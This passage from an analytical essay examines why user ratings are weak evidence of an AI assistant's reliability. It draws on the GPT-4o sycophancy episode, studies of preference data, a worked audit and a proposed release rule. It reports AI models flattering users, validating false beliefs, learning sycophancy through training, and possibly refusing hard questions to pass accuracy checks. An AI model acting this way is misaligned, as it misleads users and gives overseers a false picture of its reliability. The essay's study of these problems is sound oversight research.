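Neither post gives figures for the change in behaviour or separates the effect of the thumbs signal from the effects of the other changes. The case is therefore strong evidence that a favourable user trial can miss a serious fault, but weaker evidence that user ratings caused the fault.

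In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Many users asked for the old model back, often because they missed its warmth, and within days the company restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day.

The restored model was not the withdrawn April update, so the protest does not show that people wanted that degree of flattery. The 0.1 per cent is also hard to interpret, because most users had no access to GPT-4o by then and subscribers had to select it themselves. But the episode does show that some people can become strongly attached to one model's manner, which makes it harder for the company to correct later.

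### Ratings of potentially disempowering conversations

OpenAI has not published the ratings behind its decision, but a study at Anthropic examined a large set of ratings of its own assistant, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", which they define as a risk that the user will come away with false beliefs, adopt value judgements that are not their own, or act against their own values.

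One Claude model first filtered out conversations with no relevance to the question, such as purely technical ones. A stronger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales:

- Reality distortion is severe if the assistant confirms a delusion or invents information, and moderate if it validates a questionable belief.
- Value judgement distortion is moderate if the user regularly lets the assistant decide what is right or wrong, and severe if the user hands over moral judgement systematically.
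- Action distortion is moderate if the user delegates some significant decisions, and severe if the user delegates many across different parts of life.

Of 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025, 0.076 per cent (about one in 1,300) had severe reality distortion potential, the most common of the severe forms. In conversations rated moderate or severe on this scale, the assistant rarely invented facts and far more often validated what the user already believed. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind.

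The ratings came from a separate collection of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up than rated conversations overall, and this pattern was consistent across topics.

A developer who trained directly on these ratings would be treating the riskier conversations as better than average. The ratings also suggest that users did not generally notice or dislike what was happening. But a conversation with disempowerment potential is not necessarily bad, since someone who asks for a complete draft of a difficult message may get what they need. Also, only the scale for reality distortion comes close to measuring accuracy.

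The automatic ratings are also approximate. Sharma, McCain and colleagues report that over 95 per cent were within one level of a human's rating. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because confusing mild with moderate is only a one-level error but changes whether a conversation is included in the comparison.

### Ratings after users act on the advice

In some conversations, the harm appeared to have already happened. When users seemed to have adopted a false belief because of the assistant, the share of thumbs-up ratings was again above average. Some of these users had acted on the belief, for example by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator, and most of them still held it. The share was well below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values or accepted a value judgement that was not theirs.

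The way the researchers identified these cases explains part of the difference in ratings. The signs that a user had acted against their values included expressions of regret, such as saying that a message the assistant had drafted "wasn't me", and people who say this will naturally give low ratings. The signs of a false belief included statements such as "you've opened my eyes", which naturally go with a thumbs-up. The comparison therefore can't show how people rate advice in general after acting on it, so it doesn't establish that they rate bad advice poorly except when it concerns facts.

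It does show why later ratings would not solve the problem of false beliefs. They can capture a user's regret about sending a message, because by then the user has found out that the advice was bad, but they would miss an imaginary plot that the user still believes in.

### Who chooses to rate

All of these ratings were voluntary, which can distort comparisons between kinds of conversation as well as overall totals. Suppose 60 per cent of users are satisfied with emotional conversations and 60 per cent with technical ones, and dissatisfied users rate 2 per cent of either kind. If satisfied users rate 3 per cent of emotional conversations, to say thank you, but only 1 per cent of technical ones, the share of thumbs-up will be 69 per cent for emotional conversations and 43 per cent for technical ones, even though users are equally satisfied with both.

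Something like this could explain part of the above-average ratings, but it would have to occur within each topic as well as between topics. Users also rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

Selection also makes trends harder to interpret. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, particularly after May 2025. The assistant or its users may have changed. Or fewer people may have complained about simple failures as the models improved, so that other conversations made up more of the sample. Sharma, McCain and colleagues say they cannot attribute the rise to any single cause.

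The researchers also tested whether a reward model had learned the preference for disempowering answers seen in user ratings. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited such answers, sampled 32 responses to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had a standard Anthropic reward model choose among them. The share of disempowering answers did not change much as selection became stronger. The reward model, which was trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, therefore did not have the strong preference that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would suggest, but it did not correct the problem either.

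### What preference data reward

The concern that approval could teach a model to flatter predates these cases. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested it on data Anthropic had collected to train its assistants. GPT-4 labelled 15,000 pairs of answers for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. People also tended to prefer truthful answers, other things being equal.

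In a second experiment, Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested answers to 266 common misconceptions. The reward model for Claude 2 scored a persuasive, sycophantic answer that agreed with the misconception above a brief correction 95 per cent of the time. This figure overstates the model's bias towards false answers, because the brief corrections contained no explanation, while the sycophantic answers were the best of 4,096 drafts as scored by a similar reward model. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually scored it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45 per cent of the time. Crowdworkers who could not look anything up also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably on the harder misconceptions.

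Optimizing against this reward model had mixed effects. In one test, best-of-N sampling reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy measured. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, two kinds increased: tailoring feedback to what the user liked and repeating the user's mistakes. Some sycophancy existed before reinforcement learning, so earlier training probably contributed.

Later work has weakened the simple account that people like flattery and models learn it. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreement is appropriate when the user is right. They had a language model grade 41,783 examples from three collections of human preferences on whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than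 the less agreeable one.

| Collection | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three collections, the two answers most often agreed with the user to the same degree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often largest where agreement is appropriate. The table supports this for two of the collections. In Chatbot Arena, however, the advantage for agreeable answers was larger on invalid moral claims than on valid factual ones, and across all claims it roughly doubled from low-stakes to high-stakes conversations.

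Chatbot Arena is also the collection that most resembles a thumbs-up button, because people there vote on answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues suggest that people who judge answers to their own prompts will favour agreement more than independent judges would, because the misconception at issue is their own. The Chatbot Arena figure fits this conjecture but does not prove it, because the collections also differ in their prompts and models. The margins also do not account for length or general quality, so some agreeable answers may have won for those reasons.

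### Other sources of agreement

Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading instructions for 20 attractive-sounding values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that their screening had linked to sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony were to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They also wrote opposite instructions for each value, then trained copies of a small Llama model under each set.

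After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to promote these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of test cases, compared with 36.9 per cent for those trained on the opposites. The difference had grown steadily from 0.3 points at step 10. This directly shows training amplifying a bias in the reward, though the effect was modest. The researchers had selected the values to produce it, and 20 values chosen at random gave differences in both directions.

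Agreement can also increase after training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 points across 14 models, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. OpenAI also noticed that ChatGPT's memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. A personalised assistant may therefore agree too readily even if its developer has corrected the preference data.

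### The information in ratings about accuracy

Discarding ratings would lose information about accuracy. In Anthropic's data, raters were more likely to prefer truthful answers, and the public reward models scored answers that corrected the user higher on most prompts where the user was mistaken. OpenAI also notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That makes it useful for finding faults, even if a thumbs-up is poor evidence that an answer has none.

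This information is weakest where the user can't see the error, so a correction has to bring in something that the votes lack.

One proposal is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief:

corrected reward = reward − λ × agreement

Agreement is 1 if the answer endorses the belief and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty. If the parent had claimed that boiling removes lead, a penalty of 0.57 would cancel the advantage of the long, wrong answer, and its share would stay at 30 per cent. Shapira and colleagues prove that a penalty of this kind is the smallest change to the trained model that prevents sycophancy from rising above its starting level.

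The correction proposed by Shapira and colleagues would not bring the share below 30 per cent, and it depends on a detector that can identify false beliefs and recognise agreement even when the answer only implies it. Training may also exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their correction, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

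A correction that takes less work is to change the reward model's input. Sharma, Tong and colleagues added an opening exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed, and the same reward model then consistently selected less sycophantic answers. In a test using drafts from a model instructed to be sycophantic, the ordinary reward model chose a sycophantic answer for about 75 per cent of the hardest misconceptions, even with 4,096 drafts to choose from. An ideal judge that always preferred the truth would have done so for about 25 per cent, because some sets of drafts contained no truthful answer. The modified reward model did somewhat better than the ordinary one but fell well short of the ideal judge.

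Developers can also change the training data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend using more representative groups of annotators and reweighting the examples so that agreement is not preferred mainly where the user needs correcting. This is plausible because, in their results, the dataset designed to capture diverse values showed almost no overall preference for agreement. They did not train a model on rebalanced data, so the benefit is untested.

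Controlling for style has a clearer purpose but a limited effect. In the invented model, if systems A and B wrote answers of equal length, A, the more accurate system, would move narrowly ahead, winning 50.4 per cent of comparisons. The benefit is less clear with real votes. In Zilinskas and colleagues' French data, controlling for formatting did not bring users' rankings closer to benchmark results.

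Removing the influence of length also does not strengthen the influence of correctness. With A's lead that small, a company would need about 50,000 votes for the 95 per cent confidence interval to exclude a tie. If it checked the answers directly, it would need fewer than 400 from each system to show that 80 per cent accuracy is better than 74.

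## Deciding what user feedback may count for in oversight

Ratings arrive every day at almost no cost, while an expert may need ten minutes to check a single answer. Overseers will therefore keep using ratings, and they have to decide what the ratings entitle them to conclude. The argument against treating satisfaction as proof of reliability has four steps:

1. Overseers rely on user feedback to find an assistant's faults.
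2. Users miss some faults and reward others.
3. Feedback therefore under-reports those faults.
4. High satisfaction therefore cannot certify that an assistant is reliable.

The conclusion is right for most assistants, but every step has exceptions.

### Testing the argument

Developers rarely rely on feedback alone. Before releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI also ran safety evaluations. The evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Those for hallucination and deception were mainly used to track progress, so an ordinary false answer could lower a score without stopping a release. Developers depend on users more after launch, because the developers' own tests cover only the faults somebody thought of beforehand. They depend on users least where software can test the result, as with code that must return a known value.

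There is good evidence that users miss faults. The security company F-Secure surveyed 1,500 people in the United States and Britain for its *AI chatbots* (2026). Of those who used chatbots, 35.5 per cent rarely or never checked the answers, and 47.3 per cent said they did not question a response further if it sounded right. When asked what stopped them from checking, 37.5 per cent said they had no reliable source to check against. F-Secure has a commercial interest in people's worries about AI, and people describe their own habits imprecisely. But the results are consistent with Kim and colleagues' experiment, in which most participants never clicked on a source. Users may also reward faults, since Naveed and Fain found higher satisfaction with personas that gave way more easily under pressure.

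User ratings can be evidence of whether an answer is correct when users can check the result at once. In F-Secure's survey, 25.6 per cent said they could check easily. Someone who pastes a formula into a spreadsheet and gets an error message knows that the answer was wrong, so a rating given after trying the formula is decent evidence. Ratings are not good evidence if users give them before trying the formula, or if the formula runs but produces a wrong total that looks plausible.

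Whether a fault goes under-reported depends on how many people notice it and how many of those bother to report it:

complaints = answers × error rate × share of errors noticed × share of noticed errors reported

Complaints can reveal a widespread fault even when few users complain. Suppose 10,000 answers contain the same false claim about lead and one in 1,000 leads to a complaint. The company can expect ten complaints, and the chance of receiving none is about one in 20,000. If only 100 answers contain the claim, the chance of receiving none is about 90 per cent. Complaints are therefore a reasonable way to discover common faults, provided someone reads them, but a poor way to discover rare ones or to estimate how common any fault is.

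The formula also shows why fewer complaints may not mean more accurate answers. In F-Secure's survey, 36.8 per cent of people who used chatbots only for certain or simple tasks checked answers regularly, compared with 24.7 per cent of those who used them for many tasks. If only regular checkers noticed errors and all of a company's users moved from the first group to the second, complaints would fall by a third with no change in accuracy. The survey found only a correlation, so it doesn't show that wider use makes people check less.

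A company could use satisfaction ratings as a measure of reliability if expert checks had shown that satisfaction and reliability rise and fall together for the same kind of question and the same users. The evidence would come from the checks, and the company would have to repeat them after training on the ratings, because that training can end the correlation.

### What each signal can show

| Signal | What it can show | What it cannot show | Reasonable use |
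|---|---|---|---|
| Vote between two answers | Which answer voters would rather receive | Whether either answer is true | Choosing between answers that experts have found accurate |
| Thumbs-up | That something about the answer or conversation pleased the user | Whether the user checked the claims, or what people who did not click thought | Finding popular features to test |
| Satisfaction survey | How a random sample of users feels about the product | Errors they never discovered, or the views of people who have left | Tracking the experience over time |
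| Written complaint | A particular fault that someone can investigate | How common the fault is, or whether the user is right | Finding faults that no test covered |
| Continued use | That the assistant is worth the user's time, given the alternatives | Satisfaction with its accuracy | Estimating how many people a fault could affect |

Continued use is weaker evidence of approval than it looks. In F-Secure's survey, 83.9 per cent of active users were concerned about at least two problems with chatbots and still used them every week. Practical reasons also affect whether people stay with a chatbot. For *Action, Ease & Personalization* (2026), a Center for News, Technology & Innovation study of how people use chatbots to keep informed, Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues interviewed 53 people in India and the United States. Some stayed with one chatbot because they had customised it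 and could look up old conversations. Others moved between several whenever they used up a free allowance. In each company's data, this would look like lost interest.

None of the people interviewed had stopped using chatbots because of past errors, but the researchers recruited only people who used a chatbot at least once a week, which excluded anyone who had given up after a bad answer. In a 2026 Pew Research Center survey, about three quarters of Americans who did not use chatbots said doubts about accuracy were a major or minor reason. A company that counts only returning users leaves these people out.

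### An audit of rated answers

Suppose an auditor has 10,000 rated answers, 9,000 with a thumbs-up and 1,000 with a thumbs-down. Experts check a random 300 from each group without seeing the ratings.

| Rating | Answers | Checked | Errors found | Error rate | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 9,000 | 300 | 24 | 8% | 720 |
| Thumbs-down | 1,000 | 300 | 90 | 30% | 300 |
| All rated answers | 10,000 | 600 | 114 | 10.2% | 1,020 |

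Users had approved an estimated 720 of the 1,020 errors, or about 71 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval about 62 to 78 per cent), so the sample is large enough to show that they approved most of them. A team that investigated only the thumbs-down answers would miss all of these approved errors.

To combine the error rates in the last row, an auditor has to multiply each rate by its group's share of all answers and add the results, because answers without a thumbs-down are nine times as common as answers with one. The experts found 114 errors in 600 answers, or 19 per cent, and 90 of the 114 had a thumbs-down. An auditor who relied on these raw totals would report nearly twice the true error rate and wrongly conclude that users had caught most of the errors.

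The thumbs-down is still useful for finding errors. Experts find an error in about one in three of the disapproved answers and one in 12 of the approved ones, so a developer who wants examples of errors to fix should start with the disapproved answers. An auditor who wants to estimate the total number of errors should check mostly approved answers, because most of the uncertainty comes from them. Checking 505 approved and 95 disapproved answers would take the same amount of work and narrow the margin on the total from about 275 errors either way to 225.

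The audit also contains an estimated 700 answers that users disliked although the experts found no error. Some may have been rude, slow or off the point, and others may have been unwelcome corrections. Training the assistant to avoid every thumbs-down could therefore discourage some good answers as well as bad ones.

### Answers that nobody rated

These figures apply only to rated answers. Suppose the assistant gave a million answers in the same period and users rated one in 100. Experts check a random sample of 300 of the 990,000 unrated answers and find 15 errors, a rate of 5 per cent. The confidence interval runs from about 3 to 8 per cent, or roughly 30,000 to 80,000 errors. Even the lower figure is about 30 times the number of errors in the rated answers.

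The auditor could not have worked out the 5 per cent from the ratings, because users choose whether to rate. In their study of Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues warn that problematic cases may be more common among rated conversations than in general traffic. Ratings can also understate problems, because people who believed a false answer may have closed the window without rating it. Adjusting for topic would not solve this, since a satisfied user and a deceived one may have asked the same question.

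Companies may use rated conversations because they keep them for longer. Sharma and colleagues used ratings to study trends over a year partly because ordinary Claude conversations were kept for only a limited time. A company should therefore collect its unrated sample continuously. This raises a privacy problem, since experts may have to read conversations that users never chose to send as feedback. The company could ask for consent, but people who consent may differ from those who refuse. It could also remove personal details first, but an answer about someone's medication is hard to check without knowing what else they take.

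### A release rule

An audit matters only if its result can change a decision. A workable rule sets a minimum reliability that user approval cannot offset. It also requires experts to review cases where users and checkers disagree, and a named person to answer written warnings before release.

The company cannot release a system that falls below the accuracy floor, however strongly users prefer it. In the earlier example, A was right 80 per cent of the time and B 74 per cent, but users preferred B in about 70 per cent of comparisons. With a floor of 78 per cent, the company could not release B. If both systems were above the floor, it could release the one that users preferred, even if that one was slightly less accurate.

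The floor needs a margin for chance, which adds to the expert time required. Suppose the company allows serious errors in at most 5 per cent of answers about health, law and money. If experts check 300 answers, a system should pass only with eight errors or fewer, so that one at the 5 per cent limit passes less than one time in 20. But a system with a true error rate of 3 per cent would fail this test more than half the time. With 1,000 answers and a limit of 38 errors, the same system would fail only about 6 per cent of the time. At ten minutes an answer, the larger test takes about 167 hours of expert work instead of 50.

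An average can hide a group for whom the assistant works badly. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots on news questions and found lower accuracy and fewer citations for Hindi. The floor should therefore apply separately to each major language and high-risk topic, which multiplies the cost. A developer could also meet the floor by having the assistant refuse difficult questions, so the company needs a limit on unnecessary refusals.

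The company also should not replace the accuracy test with a simpler count of citations, because a high citation rate does not guarantee high accuracy. In the same news study, GPT-5 cited sources more often than Gemini 3 Pro (in 97.8 per cent of answers, against 84.7 per cent) but was accurate less often (85.0 per cent, against 93.7 per cent). Across the six models, the rank correlation between citation rate and accuracy was 0.31 and not significant. A real link could still exist, since with so few models the correlation would have had to reach about 0.89 to be significant.

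Experts make mistakes too. Suppose those in the audit miss 10 per cent of errors and wrongly flag 2 per cent of correct answers. The auditor can correct the totals with a standard formula:

true error rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)

This gives an error rate of (0.08 − 0.02) / 0.88, or 6.8 per cent, for the approved answers and 31.8 per cent for the disapproved ones. The estimated number of errors is then 614 among approved answers and 318 among disapproved ones. The share of errors with a thumbs-up falls from 71 to 66 per cent, so expert error at this level does not change the conclusion.

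A less accurate LLM judge could do more damage. If it missed 30 per cent of the errors and flagged 8 per cent of the correct answers, it would report about 1,430 errors in the 10,000 rated answers when there were actually 1,020. Of the approved answers it flagged, 57 per cent would be correct. The formula can correct the totals only if experts have measured the judge's error rates separately on approved and disapproved answers. Even then, it cannot identify which flagged answers are wrong. A judge can sort answers for experts to read, but its unconfirmed score should not decide whether a system meets the floor.

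The review of disagreements should begin with the 24 approved errors in the sample, because users' ratings will never reveal them. A second expert can decide whether each error matters and why the user missed it. The review should also cover at least some of the 210 disapproved answers without an error, since the user may have noticed something the expert overlooked, such as an answer to a slightly different question.

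Reviewing only the cases where users and experts disagree would bias the audit towards the users. Experts would correct their own mistakes where a user had objected, but they would never recheck a wrong answer that both they and the user had approved. The company should therefore also have a second expert recheck a random sample of the cases where user and expert agreed. This adds work and still misses errors that neither expert recognises, so the second expert should ideally have different training or sources.

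Written warnings cover faults that nobody yet knows how to measure, like the one OpenAI's testers sensed in the GPT-4o update. Under this rule, any tester or employee could write down a concern, and a named person would have to reply in writing with their decision and the evidence they considered. That person could still approve the release, or could order a quick test for the suspected fault.

The rule causes delays, sometimes over concerns that turn out to be groundless. It fails if the named person always approves, if their bonus depends on the launch date, or if people stop writing warnings because doing so harms their careers. The company can guard against this by having someone outside the product team review the replies a few months later and compare them with the faults that appeared after release.

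### Whether users may choose convenience

A user could object that nobody asked to be protected by a minimum reliability standard. Adults routinely accept some loss of accuracy to save time, and the standard could deny them a fast, pleasant assistant that they would knowingly choose.

Research on news supports part of this objection. The *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *AI Versus Accuracy?* (February 2026) reports that Northwestern University researchers interviewed 20 people who got news through AI, and all 20 preferred it to going directly to a news publisher. Nick Hagar, one of the researchers, said the interviewees knew the answers were imperfect but thought the convenience was worth it for most purposes. They used chatbots for quick orientation and still went to established outlets for deeper research and high-stakes stories. In CNTI's *Chatbot Experience*, interviewees also acknowledged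 a trade-off between efficiency and accuracy. They valued the clear layout, speed and encouraging tone, and several liked being able to ask questions they would have been embarrassed to ask a person.

These interviews do not show that people prefer less accurate answers. Participants compared chatbots with publishers' websites, which they associated with advertisements, paywalls and bias, and nobody scored the two for accuracy on the same questions. The samples were also small and made up of people who already used AI, so the wider public may feel differently. CJR cites a Reuters Institute finding that only 12 per cent of respondents were comfortable with fully AI-generated journalism.

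A more useful question is whether people know what they are giving up. Someone who asks for the gist of a football transfer rumour makes an informed trade if they know the answer may be wrong and lose nothing if it is. But suppose a parent asks about a change to school admissions and the chatbot gives a deadline that is a week too late. Even a parent who knows that chatbots make mistakes may have no reason to suspect this one, so the error goes undetected. If the parent forwards the date to other families, the error can harm people who never chose convenience over accuracy.

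The interviews show both informed trade-offs and habits that can leave errors undetected. Some of the Northwestern participants scanned the citations for names such as CNN and trusted the answer because they trusted the outlet, often without opening the link. CNTI found the same habit. Its interviewees tended to check an answer when the stakes were high or when it contradicted what they already believed. Checking when the stakes are high is sensible, but a false answer that fits the user's beliefs will not prompt the second kind of check. Users might also consider the school deadline too routine to check.

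Knowing only that "AI makes mistakes" is a weak basis for choosing an assistant, because users still cannot tell whether theirs is wrong about once in 16 questions, as Gemini 3 Pro was in the news study, or about once in seven, as GPT-5 was. Most users cannot easily work this out from experience either. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, only 24 per cent of Americans who got news from chatbots found it easy to tell what was true, although about half at least sometimes saw news there that they thought was inaccurate.

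In F-Secure's survey, 20.8 per cent of users had shared an AI answer before verifying it, which is common enough to matter. The survey did not record whether those answers were wrong or harmed anyone, so the figure measures only the opportunity for harm. The number of people exposed is probably rising, since the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) describes a small but growing share of the public getting news directly from chatbots.

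The autonomy objection is therefore strongest when users know the approximate error rate, can check answers when it matters and bear the consequences themselves. In those cases, the company can set a low minimum for reliability, publish the error rate and let users choose between a quick answer and a slower, checked one. The minimum should be higher when users cannot see the error, because agreeing to use an imperfect assistant does not mean accepting that particular mistake. If other people bear the harm, the user's preference cannot justify the risk.

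Checking an answer with a second chatbot does not always protect users as much as they expect. F-Secure found that 35.3 per cent of users had used AI to check AI, and warns that similar systems may repeat the same mistake. Yazan and colleagues found that people who consulted a second AI system were more accurate, but the researchers had planted the errors in the first system, so the second was not especially likely to share them. The benefit could well be smaller when errors occur naturally.

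### Official demands and company promises

In December 2025, 42 attorneys general of American states and territories wrote to 13 AI companies about sycophantic and "delusional" outputs (Attorneys General, 2025). They named short-term feedback from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one cause of sycophancy. They wanted the companies to commit to changes by 16 January 2026 (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter*, 2025).

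Several of their demands resemble the release rule. They want the companies to test models for harmful sycophantic and delusional outputs before release, and to publish the results. The companies should also name the executives responsible for these outputs and for product releases, tie performance reviews to safety as well as growth, and keep revenue targets out of safety decisions. Independent auditors should examine the models, and outside researchers should be able to publish their findings without company approval. Employees and contractors who raise concerns should be protected, and the companies should test whether their complaint channels work.

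The companies could decline the letter's requests, which are not legally binding. But the Attorneys General argue that state laws already require companies to warn users of risks, avoid marketing defective products and refrain from deceptive practices, and that the companies may be breaking these laws. Some statutes they cite are narrower, such as Maryland's, which requires impact assessments for online products used by children. Whether a flattering or false answer breaches a general consumer law would depend on the state and the case.

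The demands are also vague on points that a release decision depends on. The Attorneys General ask for "reasonable and appropriate" tests but do not set a maximum error rate or say what should happen when a model fails a test but users like it. They define a delusional output as one that is false or likely to mislead, which covers everything from a wrong date to encouragement of a dangerous belief. A company could not promise to eliminate all such outputs, so it would have to set separate limits for different degrees of harm. Their claim that preference training is known to favour users' beliefs over the truth is too simple, because the 2023 study they cite also found some preference for truthful answers.

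They also want a warning always visible on the screen where people type. It could remind users that errors happen, but most seem to know this already. In F-Secure's survey, 89.5 per cent said checking was fully or mostly their own responsibility, yet 70.1 per cent checked only sometimes, rarely or never. A warning attached to a particular doubtful claim would probably help more than a general one, if the assistant could identify such claims.

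In May 2025, OpenAI promised to block unreliable models even when user trials look good. This goes further than the letter in one respect, because it covers cases where user approval conflicts with other evidence. The company said that indirect measures or testers' judgement could be enough to stop a launch, and it promised to explain the known limitations of each update. Outsiders can check whether those explanations appear, but the promise contains no numerical threshold, and outsiders would not normally learn of a launch that the company blocked internally. The commitment is voluntary, and OpenAI can revise it.

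Georgetown Law (2025) argues that transparency requires consistent criteria and measurements over time, so that the public can see whether harms are falling. The complaint statistics that the Attorneys General want companies to publish would not be enough to show this. Users approved most of the errors in the audit above, and complaints can rise simply because a company has made its form easier to find. A company that publishes complaint totals should therefore also publish the number of answers given, the error rates from random samples of rated and unrated answers, and any change in how it collected complaints.
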